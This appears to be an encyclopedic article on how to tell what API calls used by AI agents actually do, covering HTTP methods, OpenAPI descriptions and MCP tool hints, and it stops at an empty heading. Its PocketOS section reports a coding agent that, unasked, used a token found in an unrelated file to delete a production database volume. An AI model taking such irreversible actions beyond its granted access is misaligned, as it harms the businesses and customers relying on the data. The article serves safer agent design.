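# Verifying the real-world effects of API actions available to software agents

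## What an API action is and what counts as its effect

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to other programs. Each operation is an API action. A shop's API, for example, might let outside software look up an order, change a delivery address or cancel a purchase. Until recently, calls usually came from code that a human developer had written after reading the documentation and trying things out. An agent, by contrast, is a program, usually built around a large language model, that selects and calls API actions on its own to reach a goal. It learns what an action does mainly from a description that someone else wrote.

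*Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how agents use API descriptions. An agent interprets the description afresh each time it plans a step and picks the operation whose wording seems closest to its goal. It retries often, and it can set off a change while it is only exploring. If the description omits a refund or an email, the agent may cause one without any sign that it has done so. The practical problem is to find out what an action does without relying on its description.

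### From a request to a tool

Most web APIs run over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. The caller sends a request with a method, an address, some headers and often a body of data. The server sends back a response with a numeric status code and usually a body. The method is one word that names the kind of operation. GET fetches something, PUT replaces it, DELETE removes it, and POST covers most of the rest. The standard meaning of POST is only that the server should process the enclosed data by its own rules. A POST can add a comment or charge a credit card, and the caller can't tell which from the method alone.

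An OpenAPI description is a machine-readable file that lists an HTTP API's operations, inputs, outputs and error formats. The format is an open standard under the Linux Foundation, and the OpenAPI Initiative introduced version 3.2.0 in September 2025 (*Announcing OpenAPI v3.2*). Developers use these files to generate documentation, client code and, increasingly, tools for agents.

A tool is an API action as presented to a language model, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for supplying tools. The client, which is the program that runs the model, requests a list of tools from a server and adds it to the model's input. When the model outputs a tool's name and arguments, the client sends them to the server, which performs the operation and returns a result. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a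 page of the specification, uses the example of "get_weather" throughout. The argument is New York, and the result is a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.

An MCP server often wraps an ordinary HTTP API. Many of these servers are generated automatically from an OpenAPI file, as Gaikwad notes, so their tools lack any information missing from the file. The MCP layer also hides the HTTP method of the underlying API call. The announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision shows a search tool being called with a POST request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A call to a tool that transfers money would also use POST, so the method doesn't show whether a call reads data or changes it.

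### A constructed example

The following case is constructed, and no real shop's API lies behind it. An agent acting for a customer sends a request to cancel order 1042, and the shop's server answers:

```
POST /orders/1042/cancel

200 OK
{"id": "1042", "status": "cancelled"}
```

The shop's software does five things to handle that exchange. It marks the order as cancelled in its database, refunds the customer's card through a payment company, emails the customer, returns two reserved units to stock and notifies a warehouse run by another firm.

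An effect of a call is any difference between the world with the call and the world as it would have been without it. This is a stricter test than comparing the world before and after the call. Suppose the shop had 12 units of the product available before the cancellation returned two to stock, and another customer bought three in the same minute. The count is then 11, a change of −1, but the effect of the call is +2 and the purchase accounts for −3. The effect also depends on when the two worlds are compared. If the shop was going to cancel order 1042 at midnight anyway because the product had been recalled, a call at 11:50 p.m. changes the order's status for ten minutes and makes no difference to it after that. Nobody can observe both worlds, so every finding about an effect is partly an inference about what would have happened without the call, though the inference is easy for an order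 that nobody else was touching.

The definition does not include what the caller knows. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) bases its whole account of agent failures on recording events in the outside world separately from the calling program's observations of them. In its model, an effect either occurred or did not, and "unknown" describes only the caller's knowledge.

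### What the response shows

People use "what the call did" to mean four different things. One is the response, a message that provides evidence about the effect but can be wrong, late or missing. In HTTP, status code 202 means the server has accepted a request but not yet carried it out. Model Context Protocol (MCP) results can include an error flag, and under the MCP schema, a client treats a result without the flag as a success.

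The intended change is whatever the caller wanted from the call, so it depends on the caller. For example, a customer who ordered the wrong size wants the order stopped, while another customer wants a refund and cares little about the order's status. Any effect other than the intended change is a side effect.

Some side effects, such as the release of stock, are changes to the service's own data. Consequences beyond the service are harder to check because they take place in systems and among people that the shop does not control. The shop's database may record that an email went out, but the email can still bounce or land in a spam folder. Sometimes the intended change itself depends on someone outside the service. In Gaikwad's example, an operation that changes a user's email address sends a verification message, and the new address stays unverified until the user confirms it.

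For a caller who wants the order stopped, the five effects fall out as follows.

| Effect of cancelling order 1042 | Where it belongs | Does the response reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order marked cancelled | Intended change | Yes, in the "status" field |
| Two units released into stock | Side effect inside the service | No |
| Card refunded | Consequence beyond the service, at the payment company and the bank | No |
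| Customer emailed | Consequence beyond the service | No |
| Warehouse notified | Consequence beyond the service, at another firm | No |

So the response shows one of the five effects. A more detailed response would help only partly. If it included a refund number, the agent could infer that the shop had asked the payment company for a refund, but would still not know whether the money had reached the card.

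An API action's effects include ones that the caller cannot see. In a 2002 discussion on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list about which actions on the web are significant, Graham Klyne proposed characterising them by their visible side effects. Paul Prescod replied with the example of a link that meant "inject patient with drug" (quoted in Klyne 2002). Following it might change nothing visible on the web but would still be dangerous, whereas a page's hit counter changes visibly and does no harm. Likewise, in the order example, the response omits the refund and the warehouse notice, the two effects where an error would do the most harm.

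### Hard cases for the definition

A read has effects if it is logged or billed. A GET request asks only for data, so IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official register of methods, lists it as "safe". Yet most servers log every request, and a paid data service also charges the caller's account. The log entry and the charge are both effects under the definition, since neither would exist without the call. This is consistent with the register because "safe" in HTTP describes what the caller asked for, so clicking on an advertisement is a safe request even though it charges the advertiser.

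As a result, almost no call is free of effects, which is awkward but seems worth accepting. Whether an effect matters is a separate question, and the answer can change with volume. A single two-cent lookup is trivial, but an agent stuck in a loop that repeats it 50,000 times spends $1,000.

Many services respond to a delete request by marking the record as deleted, which hides it from view but leaves the data in the database. HTTP permits this because a DELETE request asks the server to remove the link between an address and what the address provides, and the server may or may not destroy the underlying data. Under the definition used here, hiding a record and erasing it are different effects because they leave the world in different states. A later attempt to fetch the record can return "not found" in both cases, so the caller can't tell from that response which one happened. The difference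 matters a great deal to someone who deleted the wrong customer's record and wants it back, and just as much to a customer who asked the company to erase their data.

The hardest case is an email followed by an apology. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong order, and the shop emails the customer about the cancellation, then sends a second email telling them to ignore the first. The customer has now received two emails and read at least one, which would not have happened if the agent had never made the call. Trofimov and Novikov treat any such corrective step as an action with its own effects, and they call what can go wrong "phantom compensation". For example, a company may withdraw an offer after the supplier has already acted on it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did.

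The supplier's reaction also shows that the definition sets no limit on how far consequences extend. A customer who receives a mistaken cancellation may buy the same goods from another shop, which may then run out. Both the purchase and the shortage are differences that the call made. Anyone who tests an action therefore has to decide in advance how long to wait and which systems and people to include. A finding of "no side effects" applies only within those limits and is of little use unless the tester states them.

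### Reversible, idempotent and harmless

Reversibility, idempotence and harmlessness are easy to confuse, perhaps because all three are reassuring, but none implies another. A call is reversible if some later action can restore the state that would have existed without it, idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, and harmless if it leaves nobody worse off.

In the documentation of its toolkit for MCP servers, Nuxt, a framework for building websites, shows a tool that deletes a user account. Nuxt labels the tool both destructive and idempotent, with the comment that deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. The comment is correct, but the first call still deletes the account. Three constructed calls show other combinations.

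| Call | Reversible? | Idempotent? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a user account | No | Yes | No |
| Add an item to a shopping basket | Yes | No, a repeat adds a second item | Yes |
| Add one to a hit counter that has no reset | No | No | Yes |
| Switch off a shop's fraud checks | The setting, yes | Yes | No, fraudulent payments can pass in the meantime |

Trofimov and Novikov similarly conclude that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can capture the differences between actions. Their longer list of properties includes whether two calls commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the outcome. Adding to a counter commutes but is not idempotent, and the reverse is true of deletion.

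HTTP and MCP define idempotence differently. In HTTP, a method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same *intended* effect as one, though the server may do other things each time. IANA lists DELETE as idempotent on this basis, but not as safe. Under the MCP schema's stricter definition, a repeated call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the tool's environment. In the order example, a second request to cancel order 1042 leaves the status at "cancelled", so the call is idempotent in HTTP's sense. If the shop's software also sends a second email or, worse, a second refund, the call is not idempotent in MCP's sense. An agent that retries because it could not tell whether its first request took effect needs the stricter kind of idempotence.

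Whether an action can be reversed often depends more on the particular thing acted on than on the action itself. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent abandons the trip. It can cancel the hotel but not the flight, which is non-refundable. The same booking call could have been undone if the fare had been flexible. A single label may also not fit all of an action's effects. In Gaikwad's sample preview of archiving a project, the server predicts that the call would close 14 tasks and notify six members, and labels the whole action "reversible". Someone can presumably reopen the project and its tasks, but the six members will still have received the notification.

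MCP uses "destructive" narrowly, in contrast with "additive", according to a blog post on the labels that tools can carry (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In that sense, a developer could fairly label an email tool non-destructive, since sending a message adds something and overwrites nothing. A wider meaning is more useful for judging what an agent may do unsupervised: a call is destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, reaches other people, moves money or cannot be undone. Cancelling order 1042 meets several of these criteria.

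### Four kinds of evidence

Someone who has only the cancellation call's description can look for evidence of what it does in four places. A tester can make the call against a simulated service or in a test account, which holds no live customers, money or data, and list what changed. After a real call, the agent or its operator can check the result, for instance by fetching order 1042 again and looking up the refund. The shop's systems may keep an audit trail, a record of the requests they received or the changes they made. The shop's maintainers, who run and change the system, can also be asked what the action does.

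## What API documentation and OpenAPI descriptions leave out

An agent's operator can usually consult a description of an API call published by the service. OpenAPI files are the most exact kind of description in wide use, so they are a good guide to how much any description can convey.

The current version of the format is 3.2.1, which came out on 10 September 2026 according to Lane (2026), in *The Specification Layer*, a weekly newsletter on API standards. The release notes, the OpenAPI Initiative's *OAS 3.2.1 Released!*, list corrections and clarifications but "no significant changes", and version 3.3 is still in preparation. In this format, the constructed shop's entry for its cancellation call might look like this:

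```
openapi: 3.2.1
info:
  title: Example Shop API
  version: 1.4.0
paths:
  /orders/{orderId}/cancel:
    post:
      operationId: cancelOrder
      summary: Cancel an order
      description: Cancels an order that has not yet shipped.
      security:
        - shopAuth: [orders:write]
      parameters:
        - name: orderId
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: {type: string}
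      responses:
        '200':
          description: The order is cancelled.
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: object
                properties:
                  id: {type: string}
                  status: {type: string}
          links:
            checkOrder:
              operationId: getOrder
              parameters:
                orderId: $response.body#/id
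        '409':
          description: The order has already shipped.
```

The rest of the file would define the `getOrder` operation and the `shopAuth` credential. Based on the definitions in the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*, a caller can learn the following from each field.

| Field | What a caller learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| `openapi` | Which version of the format the file follows | Everything about the shop |
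| `info.version` | The version of this file | Which version of the shop's software will answer |
| The path and `post` | Where to send the request, and with which method | Whether the call changes anything |
| `operationId` and `summary` | A unique name and a few words on the purpose | What cancelling involves at this shop |
| `description` | Whatever the author chose to write | Whatever the author left out |
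| `security` | The credential and permission that the call needs | What else the same credential can do |
| `parameters` | The call needs one order ID, as text | Whether the ID belongs to the order that the caller has in mind |
| `responses`, 200 | A successful reply contains an ID and a status | The refund, the email, the stock and the warehouse |
| `responses`, 409 | One reason for a refusal | Other refusals, since the format does not expect authors to list every status code |
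| `links` | The returned ID also works as input to `getOrder` | Whether this caller has permission to use `getOrder` |

Four of the five effects of cancelling order 1042 are missing from the entry. It is still a respectable entry, and better than many.

### What else the format can express

An API description can disclose more by including a callback, which describes a request that the provider sends to the caller's own server as a result of the call. If the shop let callers supply a URL for refund notifications, the entry for `cancelOrder` could list the notification that the shop sends there, and a reader would learn that cancelling leads to a refund.

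A webhook is a similar message, except that the recipient arranges it separately, for instance on a settings page. The file therefore lists webhooks at the top level instead of under an operation, and nothing links an "order refunded" webhook to `cancelOrder`. Both features cover only messages to software that the API's users run, not the email to the customer or the notice to the warehouse.

Links could hint that an action is reversible, but the standard gives them no such meaning. If the 200 response to a cancellation linked to an operation called `reinstateOrder`, a reader would guess from the name alone that the order could be restored. Apache Juneau's *Class Link*, the documentation of a Java toolkit, repeats the standard's caution that a link does not guarantee the caller can use it. A deprecation flag tells callers to stop using an operation, but its value is only true or false, so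 it cannot give a date or a replacement.

Authors can also add their own fields if the names begin with `x-`. A shop could write `x-reversible: false`, but other people's tools probably wouldn't recognise it. There are proposals for shared fields of this kind, and MCP tools can already include a few labels describing their effects.

### What has no standard field

For the remaining matters an author has only free text or a private extension.

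Cascades to other records are the most dangerous of these. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, keeps a database's files on a virtual disk called a volume. In August 2026 a Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that they had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service. The volume remained with no service attached, and Railway kept charging for it. Another host might delete the disk with the service, and the two hosts' OpenAPI entries could be identical.

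OpenAPI also has no field for reversibility or cost. *Delete a volume*, a page from the hosting company Akamai, covers both in prose bullet points. Deletion cannot be undone, and it stops billing for the volume, although the owner still pays for the time used in that billing period.

A backup retention period doesn't show whether a call is reversible. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days and monthly backups for 89, but the caveats at the end of the page include "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Someone who wipes a volume relying on the 89-day retention period therefore has no backup to restore.

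A call can also notify people and take effect late. Since late April 2026, Railway has held a deleted volume for 48 hours before removing it and emailed the owner a link for restoring it. The deletion call returns `true` at once, but the volume stays in listings until the 48 hours are up. meirelon tried five ways of deleting one volume and, seeing it still listed, concluded that each had failed. Another customer, alfer-svg (2026), made the same mistake in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* and asked Railway's staff to step in. An OpenAPI author can list a 202 response but has no field for how long the remaining work takes.

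Some effects depend on account settings. Suppose the shop's software lets each merchant switch off automatic refunds. For merchants who have done so, the same request would return the same reply and cancel the order, but it wouldn't refund the customer. The author of the API description can't know which merchants have switched refunds off.

What a call can affect also depends on the credential. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token that covers all of the owner's resources and workspaces, a workspace token, and a project token that covers a single environment (one copy of the project, such as production or testing). The `security` field specifies which credentials an operation accepts, but not what a call with a mistaken ID could affect when made with a particular token.

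### What "safe" and "idempotent" mean in HTTP

An operation's HTTP method may fill part of the gap, because the HTTP standard gives methods formal properties. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE qualify. The category is meant to let programs such as search-engine crawlers follow links without causing harm.

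The HTTP standard expressly allows for servers that do something harmful in response to a safe request, though the client can't be held accountable for it. One of its examples is a web address ending in `page?do=delete`. The page's owner must disable the deletion for safe methods, but nothing in HTTP enforces this. An agent that fetches the address on a site that ignores this requirement will delete the page.

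Idempotence in HTTP also concerns the intended effect, which should be the same whether a request is sent once or several times. PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods are idempotent, and clients mainly use this property to decide when they may automatically resend a request after a lost connection. Suppose the shop had implemented cancellation as a DELETE request to `/orders/1042`. A client library could then resend the request automatically, and a bug in the refund code could pay the customer twice. The OpenAPI entry would be the same with or without the bug.

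HTTP doesn't guarantee that POST is safe or idempotent, though a particular POST operation may be both. A table in the IETF's draft standard *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) lists POST's safety and idempotence as "potentially no". Many harmless searches use POST because their search terms don't fit easily into a URL. The draft adds a QUERY method, which carries a body like POST but is defined as safe and idempotent, and OpenAPI 3.2 has a field for it. Wide adoption would let agents identify more read-only calls, but the method would still indicate only what the client requests.

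### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a single API call deleted its production database. Most of what is publicly known about the lead-up comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

By Crane's account, the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It used an API token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with one argument, the volume's ID. The volume held the production database, and the deletion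 took nine seconds.

The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had records of them and kept billing them.

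Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request, the locally stored token and the token's account-wide access. Abdelwahab also confirms that a deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone, whereas owners who made the same deletion in the company's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds.

The data was recovered, and Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him so, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups, but these don't cover every loss. A reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* attributes PocketOS's recovery to a snapshot meant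 for infrastructure-level deletions, and calls data dropped inside a database a very different scenario.

Railway then changed the call itself so that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as those in the dashboard already did. It also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how the company presents tokens to the people who create them.

The two accounts differ on backups and tokens. Crane writes that Railway stored the backups in the volume and that they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab writes that a cascading delete made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Either way, nobody could restore them that Saturday.

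Crane complains that every token had complete power, and Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed. Both seem partly right. Railway's token types limit access to a workspace, project or environment, but not to a kind of operation such as managing domains. A project token for the production environment would have given access to less, but presumably could still have deleted the production volume.

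#### What Railway had published and what it had not

Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which a client sends the name of an operation and its arguments as text to a single address. A `volumeDelete` request therefore looks much like any other, and developers have to learn what it does from the documentation. In April, a developer would have needed to read several pages to learn its effects. The most relevant page, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, has one sentence on deletion.

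| Question about the call | What Railway had published | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data go? | "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data" | The database disappeared at once, and Railway later recovered it |
| Do the backups go too? | Nothing in the API guide. A caveat on the page about backups | The customer could no longer see or restore them |
| Can the owner undo it? | A 48-hour recovery window, on the page about volumes | The window applied only to the dashboard |
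| What can the token reach? | All the owner's resources, in the API reference | A token for managing domains deleted a production volume |
| Does the deletion stay within one environment? | Nothing in the API guide | An agent at work in staging deleted production data |

The documentation did disclose both the main danger and the token's power. A copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* from August 2025 explains that a personal token can access all of its owner's resources. Crane complains that no such warning appeared on the screen where he created the token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the choice was not obvious there.

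The sentence about backups was harder to find and interpret. It concerns "wiping" a volume, which Railway's support forum distinguishes from deleting one. According to a reply to muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), for example, only deletion has a 48-hour grace period. A careful reader in April could have wondered whether the caveat covered `volumeDelete`. The API guide also describes a call that locks a backup against expiry, which might suggest that a locked backup is secure.

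Railway knew about the mismatch over the 48-hour window before PocketOS ran into it. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a customer's report of deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same call on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the window and that the deletion was permanent. The post mentions no agent, so people could evidently make this mistake without one.

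#### What the agent got wrong

Better documentation of backups and grace periods would have helped someone decide whether to delete a volume, but the lack of it does not explain why the agent was deleting one. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file.

Crane later asked the agent for its reasons and published the answer. According to the answer, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. This is the only source for the guess. The model wrote the explanation after the event, in reply to a question, and it may be a plausible reconstruction of what led to the call, so it deserves less trust than the request itself, which both sides quote.

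If the explanation is roughly right, the agent could probably have prevented the loss by looking up the ID with a single query before sending it. The same API guide lists a query for the details of a volume in a specific environment, and using it requires no knowledge of backups or grace periods.

### Does a valid description tell an agent what a call does?

Concluding that an agent knows what an API call does takes several steps beyond confirming that the API's description is valid, and developers who connect agents to APIs sometimes skip them.

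An OpenAPI file can be valid and still contain very little information, because every field of an operation is optional. For an address without variable parts, `post: {}` is a valid entry, and a reader learns from it only that the address accepts POST requests.

The description also has to be true, but a validator doesn't check this, because it only compares the file with the format and never calls the server. If the shop's developers changed their code so that `cancelOrder` also recalled shipped parcels, the sentence about unshipped orders would be false, but the file would still be valid.

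An accurate API description can still contain very little information. By August 2026 Railway was publishing an OpenAPI file that covers its whole GraphQL interface with a single operation, summarised as "Execute a GraphQL query or mutation". Reading a project's name and deleting a volume are therefore the same operation in this file. The successful response is an object that may contain anything, and a request that fails for lack of authorisation also returns status 200. Railway refers readers to the GraphQL schema for the individual operations.

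Finally, the agent has to read the description and apply it to the specific case. Even the most complete documentation of `volumeDelete` would not have shown which database was on volume 3d2c42fb. The PocketOS agent could have learned that only by querying the account's data.

An accurate description supports the weaker conclusion that the agent can build a request the server will accept and can parse the reply. The OpenAPI Initiative's claim that the format "removes guesswork in calling a service" is true if "calling" means only these two steps. The Initiative's introduction also discusses parsing and serialising messages, which suggests that it uses the word in this narrower sense.

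### Would better prose be enough?

It is tempting to answer that authors should simply write more. The `description` field takes text of any length, and a language model can make use of it where an ordinary program could not. Some companies already write such text. In Sail's *Delete a volume*, an OpenAPI entry from a company that rents out virtual machines, the description explains that the contents become permanently unreachable, and it instructs the caller to shut down every machine that still uses the volume first. The constructed shop could do as well:

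```
description: >-
  Cancels an order that has not yet shipped. Refunds the original card,
  usually within five working days, emails the customer, returns the
  units to stock and notifies the warehouse. Cannot be undone. A repeat
  request has no further effect.
```

That covers all five effects, the delay, reversibility and retries in under fifty words. It may be the easiest improvement an API provider can make. After Railway explained the 48-hour hold, its customer meirelon wrote that mentioning it in the success message would have ended the investigation at the first attempt.

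Agents could rely on documentation to learn a call's effects if its writers described them in detail, but most do not. Many teams generate their reference pages from comments in the code, and *What the Generator Can't Write*, by stevearrants, describes how developers' reminders to themselves, such as "Deletes thing.", reach the published documentation unchanged. People who build on web APIs often complain about missing, vague and outdated documentation, and public OpenAPI files often lack important information. None of the 128 function descriptions in one benchmark for agents mentions effects. A typical entry for a deletion probably describes some effects but omits others. For example, DigitalOcean's *pydo.volumes.delete()* (2026) states that the call destroys all data but does not mention backups. The call returns a status code with no body, so the response doesn't provide the missing information.

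Well-written documentation can also contain errors that are hard to notice. Glama's *volume_delete*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, describes a third-party tool for deleting Railway volumes. The description has headings for what the tool is and isn't good for, and it advises making a backup with the companion tool first. Under Railway's rules in early April 2026, an agent that followed this advice would apparently have lost the backup along with the volume. The code of a similar tool, in Glama's *volume delete*, returns the message "Volume deleted successfully" whenever Railway's API returns `true`. Since the change in late April, that message can appear up to 48 hours before the volume is gone.

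Even a good description leaves out what its author could not know, such as a particular merchant's refund setting or what a particular token can access. Omissions in free text are also ambiguous. If the shop's description does not mention an email, the shop may not send one, or the author may not have thought to mention it. A required field for notifications would at least make the author state whether the shop sends any, and a program that blocks irreversible calls could read that field directly. With prose alone, the program has to rely on a language model to interpret text that may not mention the relevant effect at all.

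## Declared effects and how far they can be trusted

An effect declaration is a claim by a tool's author or tester about what a call changes, whether a caller can safely repeat it and whether anyone can undo it. The claim can be false, and it is easy to confuse with a schema, a permission or a guarantee. A schema specifies the form of a call's inputs and outputs. The shop's schema requires an order ID, but a request that satisfies it can still cancel the wrong customer's order. A permission determines who may make the call, so an agent with the `orders:write` permission can cancel order 1042 whether or not it knows about the refund. A guarantee is a limit that some mechanism enforces. If the payment company rejects a second refund of the same charge, nobody can refund it twice, whatever the tool's author declared.

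Researchers tried to make declared effects machine-readable two decades ago. In 2004, David Martin and colleagues submitted OWL-S, a vocabulary for describing web services, to the World Wide Web Consortium. Providers could use it to specify a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. A bookseller could declare that a purchase requires a valid credit card and results in the card being charged and a book being shipped. A planning program could then chain services by matching the effects of one to the preconditions of the next. OWL-S could express far more than the labels in use today, but providers had to write logical conditions in shared formal vocabularies, and few commercial providers ever did.

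### The four MCP hints

MCP's designers settled for much less. Since the protocol's March 2025 revision, a server's author can attach four optional yes-or-no labels, called annotations or hints, to each tool. The table shows these labels for a tool that cancels orders at the constructed shop.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Value for cancelling an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | false |
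| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may go beyond adding things | true | true, since the call overwrites the order's status |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeat with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | false, unless the shop's developers have ruled out a second email or refund |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | true | true, because of the payment company, the customer and the warehouse |

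In every row, the correct value is also the default. A careful author who fills in all four hints therefore gives a client only what it would have assumed about an unlabelled tool. The four values don't indicate that the tool issues a refund, and they would also be correct for a tool that wipes the shop's database and emails every customer.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol project's blog post on the hints describes how this rule came about. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give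 it.

The defaults already assume the worst, which makes Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client that applies them learns something new from a hint only when the hint marks the tool as read-only, additive, safe to repeat or confined to a closed system. The client cannot safely accept these reassurances from an untrusted source. Warnings are safe to believe from anyone, but this client would have been cautious without them. Some clients apply the defaults less strictly, and an explicit warning can still help with those.

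Contributors have made six separate proposals to change the annotations, according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) group that reviews them. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one together, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps while using MCP in production. It is partly meant to let a client detect dangerous combinations of tools. A tool that searches a user's email is fairly safe alone, but much less safe in a session that also contains web pages written by strangers and a tool for sending messages.

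### Proposals for OpenAPI

Lane (2026) writes in *The MCP Layer Is Being Built Outside The Contract* that OpenAPI has no standard field for effects, so programs that generate MCP servers from OpenAPI files infer hints about effects from the HTTP method. Such a program would probably label a DELETE request that can be undone for thirty days as more dangerous than a POST request that charges a credit card.

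In March 2026, a developer with the username shaalin opened discussion 5255, *Proposal: Standardized operation intent/effects metadata for agent-ready OpenAPI*, on the OpenAPI specification's GitHub repository. The proposed field would classify an operation and list its effects. An example in the thread, for creating a payment, lists a change to the payment record and a financial transfer, along with upper limits on risk and cost. In the same format, the shop's entry for `cancelOrder` could list the refund as a financial transfer, which the four MCP hints can't express even together.

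One participant asked whether OpenAPI's existing tags would be enough. Another recommended starting with a private extension because agent developers had not yet agreed on such fields, and shaalin accepted this advice. The extension is now called *x-intentops-semantics*, and its schema also covers data sensitivity and risk levels.

Lane thinks the advice was right in March but has been getting worse since, because vendors are diverging. In a scan of 17,615 OpenAPI files from 7,213 providers, Lane found that only ten providers used any extension field for presenting operations to agents as tools, and those ten used thirteen different fields. One field name, `x-mcp`, has a documented meaning at one vendor, a different one in a popular generator, and no published definition in the files where Lane found it. The scan probably understates developers' work, because some add descriptions for agents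 while generating a server and then discard them, so the published file never contains them.

The OpenAPI Initiative's *Extensions Registry*, the official list of shared extensions, has 36 entries, none of which describes an operation's effects. Lane would make "destructive" a standard field rather than an extension, arguing that test tools and retry logic also have to infer whether an operation is destructive.

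The OpenAPI Initiative (2026) announced in its February newsletter that a working group would spend the first half of the year on what agents need from API descriptions, including signals of intent. Gaikwad recommends explicit metadata for operations that a caller cannot undo or that need confirmation, but doesn't define a field for it. GitHub's OpenAPI files have used a private field, `triggersNotification`, to mark operations that notify people. The field declares a real side effect, but GitHub added it for rate limiting, so that client libraries would leave three seconds between such requests instead of one. This is a narrow precedent, but it suggests that providers will declare effects when their own systems benefit.

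A declaration is useful to an agent's operator only if it exists, it is true, and the agent's software acts on it. Researchers measured each of these conditions in 2026, but in separate studies of different tools.

### How many tools have declarations

The largest count is the census by Trofimov and Novikov, who took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools. 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Trofimov and Novikov recorded only which hints each tool carried and did not call any of the tools.

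Of the tools, 74.0% have at least one hint and 61.7% have all four, but a single publisher raises both figures. That publisher, pipeworx-io, runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, and every one of its tools has all four hints. Without it, the figures fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) sampled a different part of the same registry. The sample was 400 servers drawn at random from the 7,258 active ones that users install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. Afsar launched each server once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 completed the opening exchange of messages, and most of the others never started.

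The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. Every tool's input schema was well formed, but 58.8% had no annotations. This is probably because a client may be unable to call a tool with a malformed schema, so its author hears about the problem quickly, whereas a tool without annotations still works.

| | Census, all tools | Census without the largest publisher | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the servers run | On remote hosts | On remote hosts | On the user's machine |
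| Servers with a usable reply | 4,838 | 3,564 | 195 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

Most of the gap between 26.0% and 58.8% comes from the one large publisher. The remaining 11.6 points have at least two possible explanations. Hosted servers are a different population, and they are probably newer, so more of them may have been built with software kits that fill in the hints. Between mid-July and late August, the number of remote-only servers in the registry grew by 70%, compared with 26% for servers that users can only install.

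The gap could also be chance. In Afsar's sample, each server had annotations on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122), so the 58.8% reflects 194 separate decisions rather than 2,766. The largest server supplied 300 tools, and the opposite decision there would have moved the figure by almost 11 percentage points. Together, the studies suggest that about half of publicly registered tools have no effect declaration, excluding one publisher's fleet. Neither study covers tools that companies build for internal use.

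Afsar also ran the same test on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, where 41.5% of tools had no annotations. Developers who judge annotation coverage by popular servers will therefore tend to overestimate it.

Even where hints exist, few of them mark a tool as destructive. `destructiveHint` is set on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but it has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that applies, and only 3.1% are marked as destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes these last two figures. The share of tools that really are destructive is unknown, so the number missing the label is unknown too. Trofimov and Novikov also caution that the values may not reflect what tool developers intended, since a template may have supplied them.

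### Do descriptions match the code?

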